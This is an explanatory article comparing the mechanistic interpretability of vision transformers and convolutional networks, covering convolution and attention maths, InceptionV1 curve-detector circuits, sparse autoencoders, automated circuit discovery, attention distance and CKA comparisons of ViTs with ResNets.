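# Mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

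## How the two kinds of network process an image

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, multiplies them by weights set during training, and passes on the results, usually after a simple non-linear step such as replacing negative values with zero. Anyone with a copy of the network can print its weights and activations, but a printout of 86 million weights explains very little, so researchers try to find the steps that the network carries out with them.

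Researchers first attempted mechanistic interpretability on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which recognise images by applying the same small filters at every position. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network built for translating sentences, to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, and every patch can exchange information with every other. Both kinds of network take in pixels and output a score for each class of object, but the steps in between differ so much that methods for interpreting one do not carry over directly to the other.

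### Convolution

A colour image of 224×224 pixels is a grid with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across this input. At each location, it multiplies every weight by the input value under it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). The sums form a grid called a feature map. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map. For example, a 3×3 filter with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives a large value where the image changes from dark on the left to bright on the right, and zero where the brightness is uniform.

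A convolution is a heavily restricted version of a fully connected layer. Dumoulin and Visin work through an example with a 4×4 input and a 3×3 filter, which fits in four positions and so gives a 2×2 output. A fully connected layer from 16 inputs to 4 outputs has 64 weights to learn. The convolution uses 36 of those connections, which share nine weights, and sets the other 28 to zero. The designer thus imposes two rules before training begins, together called the locality prior: each unit combines only nearby positions, and the weights are the same everywhere.

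Sharing weights has a consequence that takes one line to prove. Write $I(x)$ for the image's value at position $x$, $w(d)$ for the filter's weight at offset $d$ from its centre, and $F(x)=\sum_d w(d)\,I(x+d)$ for the feature map. Shifting the image by $t$ puts $I(x-t)$ in the place of $I(x)$. As Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, show, the feature map then shifts by the same amount, because its new value at $x$ is

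$$\sum_d w(d)\,I\big((x-t)+d\big)=F(x-t).$$

Convolution is translation equivariant, meaning that shifting an image and then convolving it gives the same result as convolving it and then shifting the feature map, except near the borders. This makes a CNN much easier to interpret, because a researcher who works out what a filter detects in one part of the image knows what it detects in the rest. Convolution is not generally equivariant to rotation, so a CNN needs additional filters to detect the same edge at different angles.

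A 3×3 filter covers only a small part of an image, but stacking layers widens each unit's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it. A unit in the first 3×3 layer has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. Each unit in the second layer combines 3×3 of those units, which widens the field to 5 pixels, and a third layer widens it to 7. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) used such stacks in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. With $C$ channels (feature maps) going in and coming out, three stacked 3×3 layers need $27C^2$ weights, while a single 7×7 layer needs $49C^2$, and the stack has three non-linear steps instead of one.

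At two pixels per layer, a unit would need 112 layers beneath it to span a 224-pixel image. Simonyan and Zisserman make the receptive field grow faster by pooling five times. Each pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the grid's width and height. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2017 analysis, found that the input's influence on a unit falls away from the centre of the receptive field in roughly a bell curve, and that the effective region fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

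### Patches, tokens and attention

ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, has 12 layers and 86 million weights. It cuts the same 224×224 image into non-overlapping squares of 16×16 pixels. This gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. (An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N=HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$.) A single learned matrix then turns each patch's 768 numbers into a token, the vector that represents the patch from here on. In ViT-Base the token also happens to have 768 entries, while ViT-Large produces 1,024 from the same patch. This step is equivalent to a convolution with a 16×16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time.

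The next operation, attention, ignores the order of the tokens. If the patch tokens are shuffled, each one still receives the same output. To encode position, the model adds a learned vector, the position embedding, to each token according to its place in the grid. When training starts, these vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn all spatial relations from data. The model also adds a learned vector called the [CLS] token to the front of the list, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The [CLS] token doesn't correspond to any patch, and the classifier takes its final state as input.

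Each of the 12 layers updates all of them in two steps:

$$z'_\ell=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell .$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the set of tokens after layer $\ell$. Layer normalisation (LN) rescales each token to a standard mean and spread. Multi-head self-attention (MSA) moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately.

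Attention works through units called heads, 12 to a layer in ViT-Base. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer. A head multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the first should draw from the second. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one; scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's result for a token is the sum of all the values, multiplied by those weights. With queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $D_h=64$:

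$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \text{result}=AV .$$

The division keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance 64, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax to extremes where training barely changes the model's weights. The table $A$ has 197 rows and 197 columns, so it holds 38,809 attention weights, and one pass through ViT-Base produces 144 such tables. An attention map is one row of such a table, usually the [CLS] row, drawn as an image.

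The MLP expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth non-linear function, and projects the result back to 768, using the same weights for every token. Vaswani and colleagues note that this is equivalent to two convolutions with a kernel of size 1. The MLP half of every ViT layer is therefore strictly convolutional, but its filter covers only one token, so information moves between patches only through attention.

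The plus signs in the layer equations mean that each layer adds to a token instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every head and MLP reads from it through one linear map and writes to it through another. The paper developed the idea on toy language models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the algebra is the same in a ViT. Before the last normalisation, and ignoring constant bias terms, the final [CLS] token is therefore exactly a sum of 157 vectors: its starting value, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Residual networks (ResNets), the CNNs most similar to ViTs in this respect, also carry a running sum, but they apply non-linear functions to it, so the result is no longer a simple sum of layer outputs.

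Elhage and colleagues also split each head into two parts that researchers can study separately. The table $A$ determines which tokens information comes from, while the product of the value and output matrices determines what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Convolutions cannot be divided in this way.

The stream has drawbacks too. Rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates need not mean anything. In ViT-Base, 36,864 MLP neurons also share a stream of only 768 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

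### Nine positions or 197

A 3×3 convolutional filter combines nine positions, using weights that are fixed after training and are the same for every image. An attention head can combine all 197 tokens, even in the first layer, though some heads in the early layers of a trained ViT draw mainly on nearby patches. The head computes its attention weights from each image, using query and key matrices that are fixed after training.

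Nothing in a ViT forces it to treat a shifted image consistently. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, shifting the image by 16 pixels pairs the same patches with different position embeddings, and shifting it by one pixel changes the contents of nearly every patch. The evidence on whether CNNs are more translation-equivariant than ViTs is mixed, although one would expect them to have a clear advantage.

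Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how far the outputs of hundreds of trained models violate equivariance under infinitesimal shifts. ViTs often did better than CNNs. The reason is aliasing, which happens when a layer produces detail too fine for its grid. The detail then appears as a false coarse pattern that moves by the wrong amount when the image moves. Pooling and the non-linear functions between layers cause aliasing in CNNs, while the largest single source in ViTs was the division of the image into patches. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) found instead that the CNNs it tested had learned more translation equivariance in their intermediate features than the ViTs. The two results need not conflict, because the 2023 paper tested intermediate features rather than final outputs,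 and used transformations that map the pixel grid onto itself rather than tiny shifts. Gruver and colleagues point out that whole-pixel shifts miss aliasing altogether. In both cases, the locality prior describes a CNN's weights much more reliably than its behaviour.

The convolutional prior reduces the amount of training data a network needs. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size unless they had strong regularisation (measures against overfitting). With 14 to 300 million training images, the ViTs caught up with the ResNets and then overtook them. Any local processing in a ViT is therefore learned, and interpretability researchers have to find it in the trained network.

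### What counts as a recovered mechanism

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of a CNN. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in one neuron or in a weighted combination of neurons, called a direction. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In a CNN, those weights form a small grid of relative positions. In a layer with 5×5 filters, the weights connecting two neurons can be viewed as a 5×5 image, which for curve detectors shows a curve. A ViT's query and key matrices have no such layout. Spatial arrangement enters through the position embeddings and through attention weights that change from image to image.

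Researchers use the same basic procedure to interpret both architectures. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) break it into splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. They complain that researchers have often skipped the last step and treated hypotheses as conclusions. The standard test is an intervention such as activation patching. A researcher runs the network on a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, copies one activation from the dog run into the cat run, and checks whether the score for "dog" rises. If it does not, the component that produced the activation probably does not carry the difference between cat and dog on its own.

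A mechanistic explanation has to do more than a heatmap, the most familiar way of explaining an image classifier. A heatmap marks the pixels that mattered for one decision, so it might highlight a dog's ear both in a network that detects ears and in one that detects fur. An account of the mechanism has to distinguish those two networks and hold across many images. By Olah and colleagues' standard, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that certain gradient-based methods produce heatmaps that do not even depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

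### The models that researchers study

Most of the research uses a few families of pretrained ViTs, which share the architecture above and differ mainly in their training.

- Supervised ViTs, such as the original ones, learn to predict human-assigned class labels.
- DeiT-III is a later supervised recipe with revised image augmentation and regularisation.
- CLIP, from OpenAI, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors.
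- OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, with models trained on public collections of captioned images.
- DINO, from Meta, uses no labels or captions: a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network, a running average of the student's own past weights, on different crops of the same image.
- DINOv2 scales this up to a larger, curated set of images and adds a task in which the student has to match the teacher on hidden patches.

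A CNN has fixed local connections that researchers can interpret almost by looking at pictures of them. A ViT has no such connections between patches, but information moves between patches only through the attention heads, whose outputs are added together, so each head's contribution can be examined separately. Removing the locality prior could therefore make a network's algorithm either harder or easier to recover.

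## What has been recovered from convolutional networks

In *Thread: Circuits* (2020), a series of articles in the online journal Distill, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer the CNN InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014, trained on ImageNet. It has roughly 10,000 neurons, counting each channel as one neuron regardless of how many positions it covers. The most thorough result concerns ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b, each of which responds to curved lines and edges at a particular angle.

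### Testing whether a neuron detects curves

A neuron that responds to pictures of curves could be responding to something that often appears with them. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379, one of the ten neurons, show clocks. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues therefore ran several kinds of test in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

The researchers began with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to maximise a chosen neuron's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives causal evidence. For the curve neurons, it produced curves every time, even when the researchers also optimised for variety among the images. If a curve neuron had responded about as strongly to something unrelated, the images would probably have shown it.

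An image optimised to be extreme is a poor guide to how a neuron behaves on ordinary photographs, where 3b:379 is active in only 11% of cases. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as containing a matching curve, an imperfect one, a curve facing another way, or none. The labels matched the activations well, and almost all of the strongest activations came from curves, but strong activations are rare. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. To check, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379, which shows what drove the neuron in a given image, and found faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none. This explanation is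 reasonable, though 55% is lower than the word "detector" suggests.

The researchers next tested how the neurons' responses depend on angle. They rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron and recorded the responses of all ten neurons in the family. As one neuron's response fell, the response of the neuron for the next angle rose, producing overlapping bell curves. This is expected if the neurons detect the same shape at different angles.

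Finally, the researchers drew artificial curves, which let them vary the radius, angle and colour separately. Some of these drawings pushed the neurons to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced a weaker response, which grew as they rounded the corner into an arc. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

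Curve detectors are predictable in a vision network, but the same methods also found features that the researchers had not expected. For example, high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues think these help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds.

### Reading the weights as pictures

All of this evidence comes from the neuron's inputs and outputs. Olah and colleagues add three arguments based on the network's weights, about how earlier neurons produce the curve response, which later neurons use it, and whether a person can rebuild it by hand.

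A convolutional layer computes the activation of neuron $o$ at position $x$ as

$$a_o(x)=\max\Big(0,\;b_o+\sum_i\sum_d W_{i\to o}(d)\,a_i(x+d)\Big),$$

where $i$ runs over the neurons of the previous layer, $d$ over the $k\times k$ positions that the filter covers, and $b_o$ is a constant. For any pair of neurons, $W_{i\to o}$ is a small $k\times k$ picture. A positive weight in its top left corner means that feature $i$, when it appears above and to the left, raises the activation of $o$. A negative weight there means that it lowers it.

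A picture of the weights between two neurons is only useful to someone who knows what both neurons detect. In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues label each neuron with its feature visualisation, and compare this to naming the variables in a compiled program. With these labels, a reader can interpret a layer's weights as a description of which feature has to appear where.

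For example, a car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1 has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its filter and from wheel detectors at the bottom. In a simplified 3×3 version, the window weights are +1 along the top row and −1 along the bottom, and the wheel weights are the reverse. A car with windows in all three top positions and wheels in two bottom corners scores 3 + 2 = 5. The same car upside down scores −5, which the layer replaces with zero. A neuron that merely counted windows and wheels would score 5 both times. Voss and colleagues also visualised the combination of features that the real neuron's weights favour at each position. The resulting grid of images shows windows above wheels.

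The curve detectors in mixed3b follow the same principle. They take input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When a simpler detector and a mixed3b detector respond to the same angle, the 5×5 grid of weights connecting them is positive along an arc and negative or close to zero around it. When the simpler detector faces the opposite way, the weights along the arc are negative. A mixed3b detector therefore checks each point along an arc for a piece of curve running in the right direction. Later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the result.

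The ten curve detectors are not ten separate puzzles. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show that when one compares detectors for different angles, the weight pictures rotate too. If $R$ stands for a rotation, and $Ri$ for the neuron that detects the rotated version of feature $i$, then

$$W_{Ri\to Ro}(Rd)\approx W_{i\to o}(d).$$

Understanding the circuit for one angle therefore shows roughly how the others work. The symmetry is only approximate, since some families lack a member and some neurons have slightly different connections. As a check, the researchers trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly but, as they had predicted, developed recognisable counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors.

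Researchers can read some deeper circuits in the same way. Over several layers, InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then merges the pathways into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The neurons for a head joined to a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports a test of this account in which removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right.

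### Building curve detectors by hand

In the most demanding test, described in *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote the circuit from scratch, setting the weights of an artificial network by hand without copying them from InceptionV1. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, from simple edge detectors up to curves. A short description covers most of the circuit's roughly 50,000 weights because the program could repeat each pattern at different angles.

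The researchers then showed both sets of detectors the same artificial curves. The hand-written neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and angles, but were less robust to varied colours and textures, which have little effect on the learned detectors. The test therefore supports the account of how the network detects the shape of a curve, but leaves open how it does so in a cluttered photograph. It is still much stronger evidence than a heatmap or a list of important neurons, because a wrong account of the algorithm would be unlikely to yield working detectors.

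### What remained unexplained

The method has trouble with the layer after the car detector, where InceptionV1 spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs instead of giving it a dedicated neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suspect that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

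Some neurons in convolutional networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, a picture of the weights between them combines 25 possible relations and doesn't show which ones matter. Language models have the same problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* names polysemantic neurons as one of the main obstacles to reading a transformer's weights directly.

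Some visualizations of weights are misleading even when the neurons are easy to interpret. Many layers of InceptionV1 reduce their input to a small number of channels before applying a large filter, so researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the nonlinearity between them. Voss and colleagues describe a case where a similar shortcut fails. Boundary detectors respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture detected two layers earlier raises their activation through one route and lowers it through another. These contributions cancel when the weights are multiplied together, so fine texture appears to have no effect, although it has a strong effect through each route.

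There is also a long tail of small weights, which Voss and colleagues mostly left aside because there were too many to inspect. They did not know how much these weights contribute to the computation. Pictures of the weights also become less informative near the output. In networks that pool over the whole image before classifying it, *Weight Banding* found that the weights of the last convolutional layers form horizontal stripes, which look nothing like an arrangement of object parts.

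In a 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well and had covered about 80% of early vision. The Distill articles treat the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons, as early vision. If the 80% refers to those neurons, the team understood about 850 of them and only about a quarter of the remaining 9,000. Understanding a neuron in this sense does not mean knowing how it fits into the whole network. Olah said in the same talk that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network.

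The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family, but it took months. They say they understood the basics at first glance and spent most of the time on details and new techniques. Still, a quick look would not have produced the evidence that makes the curve detectors convincing, and nobody could spend months on every family in a large network.

### Sparse autoencoders and automated circuits

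Later researchers went after polysemantic neurons and manual labour separately. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method that had already worked on language models, to the first five layers. An SAE approximates the vector $x$ of a layer's activations at one position in the image as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present, and training penalises the SAE for using many features at once. In mixed3b, Gorton's SAE had eight times as many features as the neurons it covered. A feature can therefore have a direction of its own even if no single neuron represents it.

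*Curve Detectors* noted that the ten original curve detectors left gaps at certain angles, and suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, helped to fill them. Gorton found curve features at some of the missing angles in the SAE. The SAE also split one double-curve neuron into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton strengthened the penalty, the leftover feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew, which suggests that the leftover was a flaw in the SAE. Another neuron, which the Distill researchers could not categorise, separated into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges.

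Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and offers examples instead of a systematic count. InceptionV1's layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton first trained the mixed3b SAE on the 5×5 branch alone, on the partly wrong assumption that each feature would stay within one branch. When Gorton trained on all branches together, curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but many other features seemed to be spread across several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied branch specialization further and concluded that an overall picture of the network was still missing.

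Automated circuit discovery aims to replace tracing connections by hand. A researcher supplies example images of a concept, and an algorithm scores the network's components by how much they contribute and discards those that contribute least. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, by Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), does this by tracing the connections between neurons that take part in recognising a concept. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* pruned AlexNet, an older CNN, separately for each of its 1,000 categories. The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score on a measure of how well a circuit can replace the full network.

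Pruning usefully reduces the network, but someone still has to work out what the remaining neurons detect and how the weights combine those features. For curves, that work took months.

The choice of example images can also change the circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, point out that adding or replacing a few pictures of the same concept may produce a substantially different result. A circuit for "African crocodile", for instance, can include a neuron that detects birds. Their remedy is to run the discovery algorithm many times, each time deleting every example with probability $p$, and to keep a component only if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs. They prove that, with high confidence, its place in the circuit then survives any

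$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, this comes to five.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on two ResNets and a ViT. On images that differed from the original examples, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. The certified crocodile circuit kept the neuron for teeth and dropped the one for birds. The guarantee covers only which neurons belong to the circuit, so a stable member can still be polysemantic.

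### How much of this came from locality

Because a CNN shares weights across positions, it doesn't need the many copies of each edge detector that a fully connected network learns for different positions. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* argues that this makes it plausible to understand InceptionV1 at all, and contrasts the model with biological vision, where a feature may have tens of thousands of copies. A ViT's MLP neurons keep part of this advantage, although position embeddings can make them respond differently in different places.

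Pictures of the $k\times k$ weights depend more directly on locality. The arrangement of windows above wheels is visible in the car detector's weights because each weight belongs to a fixed relative position. A ViT's query and key matrices provide no such picture.

Much of the evidence for curve detectors does not depend on either property. Testing a neuron with hand-labelled photographs or artificial curves, or measuring its tuning by angle, requires only access to its activation. Feature visualisation also requires gradients. Vision researchers adopted SAEs from work on language models. InceptionV1 had to learn even the rotated families that greatly simplified the curve circuit, since its architecture does not provide for rotation.

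InceptionV1's small size and the attention it received also helped. ViT-Base has more than three times as many MLP neurons as InceptionV1 has neurons in total, not counting ViT-Base's attention heads. In his talk, Olah mentions about 20 active participants in the project's online group, and the researchers had built their own tools for browsing this one model. They also started with early layers, where circuits are short and features are simple. Most neurons in InceptionV1's later layers remained unexplained even though those layers are also convolutional, so locality alone was not enough to make a network readable.

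## How much locality a vision transformer learns

Since a ViT has no built-in locality prior, researchers have to measure how far its heads reach after training.

### What the design keeps

Cutting the image into patches is a local step, since each token starts as 256 neighbouring pixels. After that, only the position embeddings distinguish an adjacent patch from a distant one.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, nearby patches have similar position embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. These embeddings improve accuracy only modestly. On an ImageNet test that gives a simple classifier five labelled images per class, ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) scored 64.2% with position embeddings and 61.4% without them. Encoding rows and columns separately, or encoding the offsets between patches, each gave 64.0%.

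### How nine heads make a convolution

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer can compute a convolution. Their proof treats each pixel as a token and uses a relative position encoding, which adds a term to the attention score that depends only on the offset $\delta$ from the query pixel to the pixel it draws on. They set the weights that respond to image content to zero and give head $h$ the score

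$$s_h(\delta)=-\alpha\,\lVert\delta-\Delta_h\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the offset assigned to that head and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The score peaks at the assigned pixel and is lower by $\alpha$ one pixel away. After the softmax, that neighbour gets $e^{-\alpha}$ times the weight of the assigned pixel, or about 1/22,000 when $\alpha=10$. As $\alpha$ grows, the head comes to draw on a single pixel.

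The head then multiplies that pixel's vector by its value and output matrices, whose product is $W_h$. The layer adds up its heads, so its output at pixel $q$ is

$$\sum_h x(q+\Delta_h)\,W_h ,$$

which is the formula for a convolution, with the matrices $W_h$ as the filter's weights.

A 3×3 filter takes nine heads, one for each offset from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$. For the filter described earlier, which detects a change from dark to bright, each $W_h$ is a single number if the image is greyscale: −1 for the three heads that attend to the left, 0 for the middle three and 1 for the three that attend to the right. If the pixels on the left have brightness 0.2 and those on the right 0.9, the left heads contribute −0.6 and the right heads 2.7, for a total of 2.1. On a uniform patch of sky, the contributions cancel.

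The construction needs $K^2$ heads for a $K\times K$ filter and a position encoding of at least three numbers per offset. Each head must also have at least as many dimensions as there are output channels.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, extended the theorem from pixels to patches. A filter less than twice as wide as a patch reaches no further than the eight surrounding patches, so nine heads are enough even for a 7×7 filter, which would need 49 heads when each token is a single pixel. They also proved that eight heads are not enough.

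ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, but it does not meet the other conditions. The patch construction needs heads as wide as the token, and ViT-Base has heads of 64 numbers and tokens of 768. It also needs a part of the attention score that does not depend on the image. The original ViT adds position to the token itself, which mixes the two. Write $x$ for a token's content, $p$ for its position embedding and $M$ for the product of the query and key matrices. Ignoring normalisation, the score is

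$$(x_q+p_q)M(x_k+p_k)^\top = x_qMx_k^\top+x_qMp_k^\top+p_qMx_k^\top+p_qMp_k^\top .$$

Only the last term is the same for every image. Training can make it dominate, but nothing in the architecture removes the other three. Li and colleagues' proof therefore does not cover the original ViT, though this does not mean the original ViT cannot perform convolution.

A theorem about what a layer can compute doesn't establish what the layer will learn in training. As Cordonnier and colleagues write, "universality results do not reveal how a machine solves a task". They then trained small six-layer models, with nine heads per layer, on the 32×32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. In one version, each head could attend only to a blurred spot at a learned offset from the query pixel. The spots spread out into a grid around that pixel, close to it in the first two layers and often further away in later ones.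 The model matched a ResNet's accuracy of 93.8%, but its heads could not respond to image content, so the experiment shows only which offsets they learned.

Small attention networks can learn convolution-like heads without being forced to, at least with a relative encoding. Another version gives better evidence of this, because its heads could use both content and a learned relative encoding. Some heads in the second and third layers still attended to one fixed offset from the query position, while others followed the content of the image. This model reached only 87.1% accuracy.

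Engineers have also used the theorem to build locality into vision transformers. *ConViT* (2021) initializes some attention layers as convolutions and lets training change them. Li and colleagues trained a convolutional version of their model and then copied its weights into attention layers, which improved accuracy when training data were scarce.

### Attention distance

To find out what full-sized ViTs do, Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches that a head draws on, weighted by the attention weights. For a head with weights $A_{ij}$ and $N$ patches at positions $p_i$,

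$$D=\frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_{j}A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert .$$

The result is then averaged over many images. A head that divides its attention evenly between a 16-pixel patch and its eight neighbours has an attention distance of about 17 pixels, while one that divides it evenly over a whole 224-pixel image has an attention distance of about 117 pixels.

In the lowest layers of a large ViT, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended only to the query patch or patches near it. Attention distances grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended to patches across the whole image. Hybrids that run a ResNet before the transformer had fewer strongly local heads, which suggests that local heads in a plain ViT partly serve the same function as early convolutional layers.

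Attention distance is a coarse measure. A head that always attends to the patch on the left gets the same value as one that averages the patches on all four sides, though only the first preserves direction. A head that splits its attention between its own patch and a distant corner gets an intermediate value.

### Comparing ViTs with ResNets

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared four ViTs with two ResNets. They trained most of the six models on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images. Individual neurons in two networks do not correspond, so the researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers represent the similarities between the same images.

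For each layer, they fill in a table with one row and one column per image. Each entry is the dot product of the layer's activations for two images, so it is large when the layer represents them similarly. After centring the tables so that every row and column averages zero, call them $K'$ and $L'$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K'_{ij}L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K'^2_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L'^2_{ij}}} .$$

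If both layers place two cats close together and a truck far from both, CKA is high, even if the layers have different widths or use different neurons. Reordering the neurons, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by a constant leaves CKA unchanged.

The ResNets fell into distinct stages, with early and late layers having dissimilar representations. The ViTs were much more uniform, with fairly similar representations even between lower and higher layers. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, and the upper half resembled the next third. The last third of the ViT was less like any part of the ResNet, probably because those layers mostly work on the [CLS] token.

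Raghu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a ViT gathers information from across the image much earlier. Using 5,000 images, they confirmed that the lowest layers mix local and global heads. They then took subsets of the first layer's heads, from the most local to the most global, and compared each subset's output with the early ResNet layers. CKA similarity fell steadily as attention distance rose. This suggests that local heads compute something closer to early convolution than global heads do, although a high CKA does not show that they detect the same edges or textures.

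The other explanation is the skip connection, the path that carries the residual stream past each attention or MLP step. The researchers divided the length of the vector on this path by the length of the vector added to it. The ratio was much higher in a ViT than in a ResNet, so each step changes a ViT's tokens relatively little. In the first half of the ViT, the [CLS] token stayed almost unchanged while the patch tokens changed. In the second half, the pattern reversed.

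To test the explanation, they trained ViTs without skip connections in one block. Layers before that block had very little similarity to layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block reduced accuracy by about 4%. This is good evidence that skip connections produce much of the uniformity. It also means that two layers with high CKA need not perform the same computation, since the second may just pass along the first layer's output. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) makes the same point and adds that layers can have high CKA while encoding different features.

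*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that later work by Mahaut and Baroni also found that representations change more smoothly from layer to layer in transformers than in CNNs.

Skip connections help a ViT's patch tokens retain information about their locations, which is useful for interpretability. In the final block of a ViT, the token for a patch inside the image still resembled the input at its own location more than the input elsewhere. Final ResNet activations were much less localised. A ViT that averages all its tokens instead of using [CLS] was also less localised, so the difference depends partly on how the model produces its answer. In the averaging model, a single late token could classify the whole image about as well as all the tokens together. Researchers should therefore check whether a ViT uses [CLS] or averaging before treating a late patch token as a description of its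 patch.

### When local heads appear

Raghu and colleagues found that the larger models, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, developed local attention heads in their lowest layers when trained on JFT-300M, but not when trained only on ImageNet, which is much smaller. ViT-B/32, a smaller model with coarser patches, developed them with either dataset. Since the larger models also classified images less accurately without the extra data, the researchers suggested that local processing in early layers matters for good performance.

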